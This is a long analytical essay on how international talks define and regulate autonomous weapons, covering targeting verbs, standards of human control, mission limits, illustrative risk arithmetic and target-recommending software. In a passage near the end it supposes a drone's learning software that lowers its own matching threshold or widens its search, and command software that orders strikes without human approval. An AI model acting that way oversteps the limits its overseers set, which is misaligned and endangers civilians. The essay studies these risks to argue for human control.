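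The word "or" in that phrase would make a definition cover more weapons, because a weapon would count as autonomous if it performed any one of the functions without human intervention, whereas "and" would require it to perform all of them. The November 2024 draft joined the first two verbs with "and/or" as a compromise. Supporters of "and" cited the group's 2019 report as their authority, but Sari points out that the report says "or". In 2023, the United States and several allies submitted draft articles that used "and" in the preamble and "or" in the operative text.

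In May 2025 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed the problem by deleting "identify". A weapon now had only to "select and engage" targets to meet the definition, and he explained that selecting included identifying. Many delegations liked the change because it left fewer loopholes. Others objected that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that the shorter wording blurred the boundary with weapons outside the group's mandate.

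The ICRC then proposed restoring the verb "identify", reversing its 2015 position. It also proposed defining the verb as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a pre-determined target profile. The December 2025 draft restored the verb but left out the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 14 no 1* (2026) records that in den Bosch presented the change in informal consultations, together with the new sub-paragraph on target parameters. He meant that sub-paragraph to stop states from arguing that a weapon does not identify its targets because people wrote the profile.

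Supporters of using three verbs say the wording follows the targeting cycle more closely. Identifying an object as a tank is different from deciding to attack that tank rather than the one beside it, and a machine might do either without the other. Supporters also think that naming identification strengthens the link with the rule of distinction. At the August meeting, South Africa wanted to write "positively identify" to add some certainty and reliability. I think that would have been a mistake, because a weapon that identifies its targets badly could then arguably fall outside the definition.

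Those who wanted "or" feared that "and" would make the rule easy to evade. A state could keep a person in charge of one function in name only, for instance by having an officer approve every target the machine proposed, and then say the weapon was not autonomous. Their opponents replied that "or" would cover weapons that armed forces already use lawfully.

Sari would go back to two verbs. He finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's discussions: detecting that something is there, recognising the one target a weapon was sent to hit, matching an object to a profile, building the profile, and classifying a target in law. People do some of these tasks before launch and the machine does others afterwards, so nobody can assign "identification" as a whole to either people or the machine. He makes the same point about selection.

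He then considers what "and/or" would add. If a machine identifies and engages targets but people make every choice between them, people have preselected the targets. If people do all the identifying, including the final identification of the particular object, and the machine only applies a programmed rule for approving the attack, people have again in effect preselected the targets. Neither arrangement should count as autonomous, so "and/or" adds nothing. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version written just before the final session, he urged the group to drop the third verb and focus on which tasks people perform before activation.

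The group kept all three verbs. Sari's argument about the wording is stronger, but the practical loss is small, because the sentences about specific targets and sets of potential targets now largely determine what the definition covers. France, which supported the three-verb text, described it as covering systems that select a target by first identifying it, which is close to Sari's reading. His solution also does less than he suggests about the officer who approves everything, because that officer intervenes in the process whether the definition has two verbs or three.

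### Harpy and SPICE-250

The Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting munition, shows how the division of tasks works in practice. Operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is, and it breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting.

People have already decided that active hostile radars are military objectives, assembled the library of hostile signals and set how close a match must be. The Harpy collects signals, assesses the match and singles out one emitter. Its task is fairly easy because the signal it looks for comes from the equipment that makes the site a military target, but the signal does not show who is standing next to the antenna.

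The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by Rafael, has an automatic target recognition mode. Before the strike, the system learns what certain types of target look like. In flight, it compares the view from its electro-optical seeker with what it has learned. The user sets the policy on whether the bomb may attack a secondary target.

According to the Lieber Institute article, the division of labour is the same in both weapons, but the machine's share is larger in the SPICE-250. The bomb relies on visible features as a proxy for the legally relevant facts. A rocket launcher is a military objective because of what it is and does, but the seeker can detect only its appearance, and a lorry of similar shape may look much the same. The bomb must also track the object from detection to impact.

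The user's settings for secondary targets can also determine whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Planners who send the bomb at one launcher they have located, and forbid any substitute, have selected the target themselves. But if they let the bomb attack another object of the same type when it cannot find the launcher, it may select one that nobody has seen.

### What is known from Ukraine

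Radio jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to automate the end of an attack. Pilots commonly pick a target on the video feed and lock the drone onto it, so the drone can steer itself over the last stretch if the link fails. Under the directive, this is semi-autonomous because the pilot has selected the target and the software only guides the drone to it.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russian forces were using a Russian attack drone, the V2U, in the Sumy region and that it could search for and select targets with artificial intelligence. The agency published details of the drone's components, including an Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module, and said the drone probably navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain.

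The agency works for one side in the war, but it also has to give accurate information to the soldiers who shoot these drones down. The hardware only partly supports its account. A computer that can match terrain can also run software that recognises vehicles, so finding one in the wreckage shows that the drone could have selected targets, but not that it did. Russian crews could send the same aircraft to fixed coordinates, to a vehicle that a scout had already found, or along a road to attack any lorry it recognised. The machine chooses the specific target only in the last case.

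Other public evidence is less specific. Stop Killer Robots told the August meeting that reports of battlefield use and testing were rising, including of systems that could detect and kill people autonomously, and that there were also reports of civilian casualties. It did not name a weapon or an incident in that statement. Ukraine's delegate asked the group to consider realistic scenarios for using these weapons. Turkey's delegate argued that systems may need limited autonomy to complete a mission when jamming disrupts communications.

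The V2U drone meets the capability test in paragraph 25 if its software can do what Ukraine says, and engineers with a working copy could check whether it can. To establish whether the drone selected the target in a particular strike, investigators would also need the mission settings and some record of what the Russian crew saw before launch.

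## Standards of human control and judgment

With the V2U's settings and a recording of everything its crew saw, investigators could work out whether a person or the drone picked the lorry. They would still need a standard for whether the people involved had enough control. Campaigners proposed one, "meaningful human control". The US Department of Defense requires another, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the expert group in Geneva spent years on a third, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The standards have similar wording but differ on who must have control, what they must control, and when.

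### What campaigners meant by "meaningful"

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British policy, where it called for such control over individual attacks. A general who approves a whole campaign has some control over it, but the group wanted a person's judgment much closer to each strike. In November 2013 it listed three requirements. The operator and the planners must know about the target area, why an object is being treated as a target, and what effects the weapon will have there. A person must take a positive step to start the attack, and the people who weighed the information must answer for the outcome.

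Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper. They began with two cases that most people reject. Either a machine applies force with no human control at all, or a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, with no real awareness of what is going on. The person in the second case has control in a literal sense, because nothing fires unless they press the button, but the word "meaningful" excludes this case. Roff and Moyes asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with some potential to intervene, and accountability.

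In a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from weapons that armies already use. Soldiers have often fired with a poor idea of what they would hit, so a standard stricter than ordinary practice would rule out many weapons that nobody considers robotic. Their standard requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the attack is lawful. It also requires designers, testers and trainers to have made effective control possible, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to intervene after launch. An ordinary homing missile that nobody can recall therefore meets their standard easily, but meets Roff and Moyes's less easily.

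### Why the American rule is about judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Neither provision specifies when the judgment must happen. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department kept the wording on judgment when it revised the directive, and that a change would have been very significant.

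The directive doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop", though people often summarise its policy that way. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot fire until they approve, on the loop if it will fire unless they stop it, and out of the loop if they can do neither. Requiring a person in the loop would contradict much of the directive, which sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own. A ship's gun in automatic mode has a person on the loop. With a radar-hunting munition that has no communications link, everyone is out of the loop after launch, and the department could still approve it.

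Under the American directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its users intended must break off or request further input from the operator. Interfaces must offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. None of these provisions requires a person to approve each target. The directive is also looser than some sympathetic accounts suggest. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says the American standard means in practice that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the system when necessary.

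The United States prefers "judgment" to "control" for several reasons. In a 2018 working paper, it argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, by reflexively approving whatever strikes the machine recommends. It also argued that automation can carry out a commander's judgment better than manual control does, as when a guided bomb hits the chosen truck and an unguided one would have hit the house beside it. Roff and Moyes's button-presser illustrates the same problem as the first argument, but they kept the word "control" and concluded that it needed an adjective such as "meaningful".

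American delegates also object to any fixed threshold. According to the Lieber Institute article, a system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition in a city. A uniform rule might also hamper armies whose enemies ignore it. The article adds that a rigid requirement of meaningful human control could force operators to stay in manual mode at all times. This last objection is weak because hardly any serious proposals would require constant manual control.

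A more serious difficulty is that a person can exercise judgment without having the power to act on it. An officer may weigh an attack carefully and learn an hour later that a school bus has stopped beside the target. If the officer can no longer control the munition, deciding to call off the attack will not protect the children on the bus. The word "appropriate" does not settle whether that is acceptable, and the department that wants the weapon decides what is appropriate.

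### From a ban to "control and human judgment"

The Geneva standard began as a prohibition. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 draft would have banned the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts replaced the ban with a statement that such judgement and control is "needed to ensure the use and effects of LAWS" comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it. In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, or its Geneva equivalent, and said it cared more about the substance than about the term.

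In den Bosch had also moved the standard to another part of the draft. According to Reaching Critical Will, he did so because one part dealt with existing humanitarian law and the other with obligations specific to these weapons. The move was sensitive because Israel and others hold that human control is only a means of complying with the law and has never been a rule in itself.

The December draft listed ways to provide the control, including a responsible chain of command, a person who assesses the legal obligations, and limits on the mission, such as its area and duration. It also included a measure under which people could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon would destroy itself or switch itself off. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after an hour would meet this measure even if nobody could deactivate it during that hour.

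| Standard | Who | Over what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control (Article 36) | The operator and the planners | Each individual attack | Up to launch; Roff and Moyes add a potential to intervene |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | Commanders and operators | The use of force | No fixed moment |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (December 2025 draft) | Those responsible for the weapon's use, in a chain of command | The weapon's use and effects | Across its life cycle |

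In March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this as too weak, according to Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*. For the final session, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, tried a different compromise. He reversed the order of the nouns to make "control and human judgment" and moved context into its own paragraph.

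The new word order mattered because "human" now described only the judgment. Pakistan's delegate told the United Nations meeting of 1 September that this invited the reading that "a machine could control itself". He said that people set the area, the time limit and the target profile, and that nobody else would do so. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. Britain disagreed, arguing that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an armed force needs. For instance, software that keeps a drone inside a boundary is a control even when no person is steering. Pakistan could accept that example because a person drew the boundary, but the wording might help a government whose system draws its own boundary.

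Israel preferred the new order for a different reason. It thought "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, suggested that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates.

The final report used the reversed phrase. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records In den Bosch's summary that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch paraphrases the report as affirming "human control and judgment", which applies "human" to both nouns. Turkey stated for the record that these passages neither set a new standard nor require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

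Of the late deletions, removing "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" affects control most directly. These words were in an earlier draft, had disappeared by December 2025, and were back in some form by the last week. Stop Killer Robots calls an adequate understanding of a system's effects a key component of meaningful human control, and says that understanding depends on these qualities. At the United Nations meeting of 2 September, Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", arguing that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and keep its effects lawful. Britain explained that "traceable" normally refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, and has little to do with finding the responsible officer.

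A smaller change in the same passage may matter as much. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that the people in charge understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text now required only that these things can be understood. An army could meet that requirement by providing a good manual, even if the officer on duty had never read it.

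### Control of the weapon or of its effects

By the last week, most delegations that argued for human control had stopped asking for control of the machine. The ICRC told the United Nations meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon system directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. A mortar crew, for example, cannot control a shell in flight, but it can know where the shell will land and who is there.

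Timing is harder with a loitering munition, whose effects depend on the hour or two after launch, than with a shell, whose effects depend on the few seconds after firing. Under the draft of 1 September, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a state could fulfil the whole duty by making this determination in good faith beforehand, regardless of how much power it had to constrain the weapon later. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act that even a very careful commander can lack.

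Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the Irish text did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply their judgment to the weapon whenever the law calls for one. Norway had in mind the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change.

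Norway's reading deals with both cases sensibly. An eight-second engagement leaves no time for a second judgment, so the crew's control has to come from what they did before switching the gun to automatic. Circumstances can easily change during a two-hour search, and an officer who cannot reach the munition cannot act on a second judgment, which the law may require. Such an officer would need a communications link to the munition, a much shorter search, or a place where very little is likely to change.

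### Tracking and tracing

The fullest philosophical account of meaningful human control comes from a 2018 paper by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who separate guiding an action from being able to prevent it. For example, a learner driving a car with dual controls turns left, as her instructor wanted. If she had tried to turn right, the instructor would have overridden her. She could not have gone any other way, but on Fischer and Ravizza's view she still guided the car, because the turn came from her own capacity to respond to reasons.

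Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to whole systems of people, software and hardware, and they set two conditions.

**Tracking** requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to test this is to ask whether the behaviour would change if the reasons did. For example, if a system fired on a vehicle, the test is whether it would have held its fire had the vehicle been an ambulance.

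**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A system can meet both conditions with no one watching it, and having an operator at the console does not ensure that it meets either.

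A ship's defence gun, supervised by a sailor, responds to an object's speed, heading and range. On an open sea, with hostile missiles about and friendly aircraft ordered to keep clear, the crew almost always has good reason to shoot an object that is fast and closing. Those reasons are not among the gun's criteria, but the system as a whole tracks them because people have arranged the surroundings so that the gun's simple criteria give the right answer. Tracing holds if the captain knows which objects the gun cannot tell apart and accepts responsibility for switching it on.

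The arrangement can fail through human error. During a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for it. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the ship to fire before the plane was out of the gun's range. The gun could not take the two friendly airmen into account, so holding fire for their sake depended on that officer.

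Suppose a new sailor now sits at the console, with orders to press the stop button if anything looks wrong. The screen shows missiles and airliners as identical dots, and he has several to watch. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last five kilometres in about 17 seconds. The button works, but if one of the dots were an airliner, the gun would still fire at it, because he would have no way to know in time that he should press the button. Tracking therefore fails. He cannot supply the tracing either, because he doesn't know how the gun chooses its targets. The captain may know, but the gun would still fire at the airliner.

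An operator cannot stop a loitering munition that is out of radio contact, but the munition may still be under better control than that gun. Suppose an officer sends a munition like the Harpy to hunt hostile air-defence radars for ten minutes over desert that a scout has just searched. Reasons against an attack, such as a family camped beside the antenna, are very unlikely to arise in that time, so the munition's behaviour tracks the reasons that matter.

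If the officer sends the same munition over a district with roads and villages for two hours, it will not respond if a ceasefire begins or a medical team arrives. Tracing may be as good as before, since the officer may understand exactly what the munition will fail to notice and accept the blame for it. But that understanding does not restore the officer's control, which is roughly the complaint Pakistan made about diligent commanders.

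The account also has weaknesses. It depends heavily on which reasons count as "relevant", and people disagree about that. A commander's reasons may conflict with the law, and a weapon that faithfully tracked a war criminal's wishes should not pass the test. Tracking is also a matter of degree, since every weapon fails to respond to some reason that could matter, and the philosophers do not give a cut-off. The tracing condition is rather lenient, since it can be met even if the only person who understands the system is a designer who left the company years ago. A rule for armies would probably need to require that someone in the chain of command for the attack understand the system.

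### Is "meaningful" empty?

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in Geneva. He writes that some people take meaningful control to imply a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises a degree of it by coding a targeting function years before the battle. He also thinks the standard is too passive, because an army can install every mechanism of control, including "a kill-switch that you’ll never touch", without obliging anyone to use it.

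He proposes "mindful" human control instead. The user must be present, conscious and undistracted, and aware of their own biases, tiredness and stress. The weapon's interface can help, for example by blocking approval until the user has checked other sources for civilians near the target. If it is too late for diplomats to change the term they use, he suggests that investigators could at least ask whether the user paid attention and whether they trusted the machine uncritically.

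These are good questions to ask about a person approving a strike. But mindfulness is a state of the operator, and the sailor with the identical dots could be fully mindful and still be unable to tell a missile from an airliner. Holland Michel writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which seems to rule out most last-second missile defence. He also does not explain how an investigator would measure mindfulness, so "mindful" may be no more precise than "meaningful".

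Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that existing humanitarian law sets a minimum standard for meaningful human control, whatever the term's supporters intend, because states cannot sensibly interpret it in a way that undercuts distinction, proportionality or precautions. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will attack does not meet that standard. The same reasoning counts against an overly strict interpretation, since requiring a human to control every shot could lead to more civilian deaths if the machine were more accurate. But a minimum based on existing law gives campaigners only what their opponents say the law already provides.

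Other defenders of the phrase see its vagueness as useful because it made agreement possible. Governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted almost nothing could all say they favoured meaningful human control, which kept them in the talks. That is plausible for the early years, but it explains the drafting stage less well, when each side tried to fix the words in its own favour and the agreed phrase left out "meaningful". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September whose title refers to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The substitute won consensus, but Turkey's statement shows that at least one party accepted it on the understanding that it changed nothing. The word is still used outside the text. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the middle of the Review Conference, urges states to preserve meaningful human control over the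 use of force.

Sari prefers an open concept to a poor definition, and the history of the standard partly supports him. Under a definition that required a working stop button, the blindfolded sailor would have passed and the ten-minute search over empty desert would have failed. Lawyers also work with undefined terms elsewhere. Nobody has defined "excessive" civilian harm, but officers can learn its meaning from military manuals, training exercises and a few court cases.

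There are far fewer worked cases of control over autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has begun to collect some. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), UNIDIR planned four morning workshops during the September session, where delegates would work through the legal questions raised by realistic scenarios from land, sea and air.

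## Limits set before the weapon is activated

When nobody can reach a munition after launch, people can control it only through what they decide beforehand. They can limit what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. A hunting licence sets much the same kind of limits. It may allow a hunter to shoot two red deer in one forest during November, and the hunter then chooses which ones.

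Some of these limits are easier for a machine to keep than others. A time limit needs only a clock, and a limit on the number of attacks needs only a counter. To stay inside an area, a munition must determine its position, which is hard when the enemy jams satellite navigation. A limit on target types depends on software identifying targets correctly, and misidentification is a large part of the reason for the other three limits.

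Several governments regard such limits as a full form of control. Israel's delegate told the United Nations meeting of 1 September 2026 that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. Canada likewise thought that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack.

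### Finish, stop or ask

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires testing, training and procedures to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as homing missiles.

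Suppose an officer gives a munition 40 minutes to find a radar in a valley. Headwinds slow it down, and it has searched only half the valley when the time runs out. The radar is probably in the other half, but the munition may continue only if the officer allows it more time. If it has no radio link to request this, it must give up the attack.

The directive sets no maximum time or area. A three-day search of a whole province would satisfy this provision if the commander intended it, although the law of war might still forbid the attack. The provision also works only if the weapon can detect that it is about to break its limits. Jamming can corrupt a munition's position data and cut its radio link at the same time, so it may drift out of its area with no sign that anything is wrong. The directive partly addresses this by requiring confidence that weapons will function as anticipated against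 adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. Designers can also make a munition abandon its attack whenever it cannot confirm its position, but then an enemy with a good jammer could defeat most of these munitions.

### What happened to the limits in Geneva

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts draft of December 2025 would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Under the draft, states should help people anticipate and control the effects by restricting the types of target, the duration and geographical scope of the operation, and the number of engagements the system could undertake autonomously. A separate measure would have kept the weapon within a defined perimeter and allowed it to attack only "military objects".

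The prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate is probably still in the final report. It was paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft, and on the last day of the session Turkey's delegate named paragraph 32 among those that used the word "must". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had paired this paragraph with a requirement for predictability and the related qualities that the group deleted. So attackers probably still have to foresee a weapon's effects, but the report requires less of the technology that would let them do so.

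By the final week, the draft no longer included a limit on the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked to restore it, and the ICRC argued that it gave concrete guidance on scale and did not merely repeat the other limits. Robert in den Bosch told the United Nations meeting on 3 September that the measures in his revised draft were essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, with some clarification. Digital Watch's summary of that report mentions target types, duration and scope but not the number of engagements, so the revised draft probably still omitted that limit.

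The remaining text was fairly loose. The ICRC noted that the measures set no maximum area or time and that two of them required only that users "can" do the things listed, and it gave this as a reason not to weaken them further. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, because different circumstances call for different measures.

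The measure on timely deactivation was probably kept as well, although its wording may have changed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list it among the deletions.

The evidence is firmer for the rule that a system may not change its own mission parameters. In December the draft prohibited the system from changing them "significantly" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Reaching Critical Will reports that the word "significantly" raised concern in January. In den Bosch later replaced "substantially" with "material" throughout the text because he found the older term unhelpfully ambiguous. The rule became paragraph 36(d) of the final report.

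### How much a smaller search area helps

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the limits can do. An officer sends an armed drone to find tanks in an area of 40 square kilometres. The area contains 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre that look somewhat like tanks, such as tracked excavators, which makes 20 in all. For each one, there is a 2% chance that the software will wrongly match it to the target profile. The expected number of wrongful matches is:

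40 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.4

If the errors are independent, the number of wrongful matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of no wrongful match is e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one is about 33%. If the officer cuts the area to 10 square kilometres, the expected number falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one falls to about 10%.

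However, the smaller area is an improvement only if the officer has intelligence suggesting which 10 square kilometres the tanks are in. If they are equally likely to be anywhere in the 40 square kilometres, a drone that searches a quarter of the area will also find only a quarter as many tanks on average, and it will make just as many wrongful matches for each correct one.

The simple model also leaves out traffic and errors that occur together. The last two rows of the table add them.

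| Search | Civilian vehicles checked | Expected wrongful matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sq km, one pass | 20 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10 sq km, one pass | 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 sq km for two hours, with traffic | 25 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 40 sq km, one pass, errors occurring together | 20 | 0.4 | 2% |

In the third row, each vehicle stays in the area for half an hour on average before another replaces it. About 20 more vehicles enter over two hours, which makes two hours over the small area more dangerous than one pass over the large one. An area limit therefore achieves little without a time limit. A column of people fleeing a nearby town would raise the risk much faster than ordinary traffic.

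In the fourth row, the software fails only in a certain kind of low sunlight, which occurs on 2% of missions, and then it mistakes every excavator for a tank. The expected number of wrongful matches is still 0.4, but there are none on 98% of missions and 20 on the rest. A drone with enough missiles would attack all 20 excavators. Cutting the area to a quarter would still expose five of them, whereas a limit of two engagements would allow the drone to attack at most two. This is the best argument for the limit that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted restored, because limits on area and time cannot replace it.

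Even the fuller version counts only mistaken vehicles and leaves out civilians standing beside a real tank. It also assumes the 2% is correct, but engineers would have to estimate it from tests, and the estimate could be badly wrong in a different landscape or against an enemy who disguises tanks as farm machinery.

### Who chooses what

In this example, people have set the drone's goal of destroying tanks and the limits within which it may pursue that goal. The drone selects the means, such as its route and altitude, and the particular tanks it attacks. Similarly, an official who issues a hunting licence does not choose which deer will die. But the hunter may spare a doe with a fawn for reasons not stated on the licence, whereas the drone can hold its fire only on grounds that people have built into its software or its orders.

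The rule on mission parameters keeps humans in control of the mission's limits. The drone could often destroy more tanks by searching a wider area, so software that revises its own plans to achieve its goal might well widen the area unless something prevents it.

Before the group adopted the report, Turkey put its interpretation of paragraph 36(d) on record. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey reads the paragraph as allowing a system to act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect itself, as long as it stays within parameters that a person authorised beforehand. Nobody else commented on this before In den Bosch suspended the meeting.

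Navigation fits easily within Turkey's reading, because changing route inside the permitted area only changes the means. Self-protection can also involve only a change of route, as when a drone swerves to avoid gunfire, but a drone that shoots back at an anti-aircraft gun has attacked something it was not sent to attack. If its orders allowed it to engage anti-aircraft guns, a person had still set that limit. If they only allowed it to protect itself, the software would have to determine what counted as a threat, and the list of permitted targets would no longer restrict it much.

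Machine learning raises a similar problem because it can change a mission without changing any limit the officer typed in. Suppose the drone finds no tanks and its software responds by accepting weaker matches. The area, the time and the word "tank" stay the same, but the chance of a wrongful match for each excavator rises from 2% to 6%. Over 40 square kilometres, the expected number of wrongful matches rises to 1.2 and the chance of at least one rises to about 70%, the same increase in risk as tripling the search area.

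Paragraph 36(d) covers this if the matching threshold counts as a mission parameter and the change is "material". A sensible test would be whether the officer might have decided differently about the attack had she known of the change. By that test, a new threshold can matter more than a small change to the search area's boundary.

### When the limits hold and the attack still goes wrong

A machine can stay within every limit and still do something nobody foresaw. Suppose the officer allows one attack on one tank, within 10 square kilometres and one hour. The drone finds the tank just after it has stopped on a bridge crowded with refugees, and fires. The type of target, the place and the time were all within the officer's limits, but she had set no limit on firing near a crowd. She would have called off the attack if she had seen the bridge.

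The ICRC described to the meeting a "layered response" in which states would first ban the systems that are hardest to control and then restrict the rest. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people.

The first ban does not require users to know which tank a drone will hit. The officer in the calculation cannot say which excavator is at risk, but she has a rough idea of how often mistakes happen and can decide whether the risk is acceptable. If her army had tested the software only in deserts and she used it in a snow-covered town, she would have no idea how often to expect mistakes, and the ban would apply. Singapore's delegate reminded the meeting that attacks are legally judged by what attackers can expect beforehand, and that the law does not require perfect prediction.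 On that view, the refugees' presence on the bridge may simply be bad luck, unless the officer had reason to expect people to flee that way. The ICRC has also suggested confining autonomous weapons to situations where civilians are not present, which would address the risk to the refugees more directly.

The second ban proposed by the ICRC would go beyond existing law. It would prohibit developing and using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would cover a weapon that recognises a person carrying a rifle, but not one that recognises tanks, even if it could kill their crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

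The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A sensor may be unable to tell a wounded or surrendering fighter from one who is still fighting. The ICRC also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

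For similar reasons, it wants to limit the remaining weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target in the morning and an ordinary bus again by the afternoon. A tank's status changes much less often, so an officer's judgment about it is more likely to still be correct at the time of the strike.

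Keeping civilians out of an area does not ensure that a sentry gun there will fire only at attackers. The border between the two Koreas is about as close as any real place to a fenced strip of land that civilians never enter, which is the setting a defender of anti-personnel systems might point to. In November 2017, a North Korean soldier ran across it to defect while his own side shot at him. A gun on the southern side that fired at any human figure coming from the north would have shot at him too.

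The July draft contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the restriction to objects that are military by nature. The summaries of the adopted report by In den Bosch (in the United Nations transcript) and Human Rights Watch mention neither provision.

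## Human approval of targets proposed by software

If a drone were about to strike a bridge with refugees on it, an officer who looked at the target just before the strike would see them. An army can have a person look at every target and use software to find the targets for that person. Lawyers call such software a decision-support system because it only proposes or ranks targets, while people formally decide whether to strike.

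Suppose a decision-support system searches drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio calls, and finds 40 possible rocket launchers. It ranks them, suggests a weapon for each and shows the list to an officer, who approves 38. Under the American directive, no autonomous weapon was used, because an operator selected every target. Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report excludes the attacks for the same reason. Both conclusions hold whether the officer studied each launcher for ten minutes or clicked through the whole list in two minutes.

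### Should command software count as a weapon?

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposed a wider definition of autonomous weapon systems. Its *Defining Autonomy* would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including an agent "running as the software that commands one and directs the force".

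The proposal addresses a gap. Suppose software at a headquarters picks out a launcher, sends its coordinates to a guided rocket and orders the rocket to fire, all without human approval. The rocket only flies to the coordinates it is given. The software selects the target, but many officials would hesitate to call a program on a server a weapon. A reviewer who examined each separately could conclude that neither was an autonomous weapon, although no person had chosen the launcher. Paragraph 25 probably covers the pair because it describes components operating together, but the American directive is less clear.

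CSIS expects software to take over these decisions soon. It reports that drones now fly about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that a strike with a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army short of soldiers therefore has a strong reason to automate some of those jobs. CSIS also cites the White House memorandum of June 2026, which requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems and does not limit this requirement to munitions.

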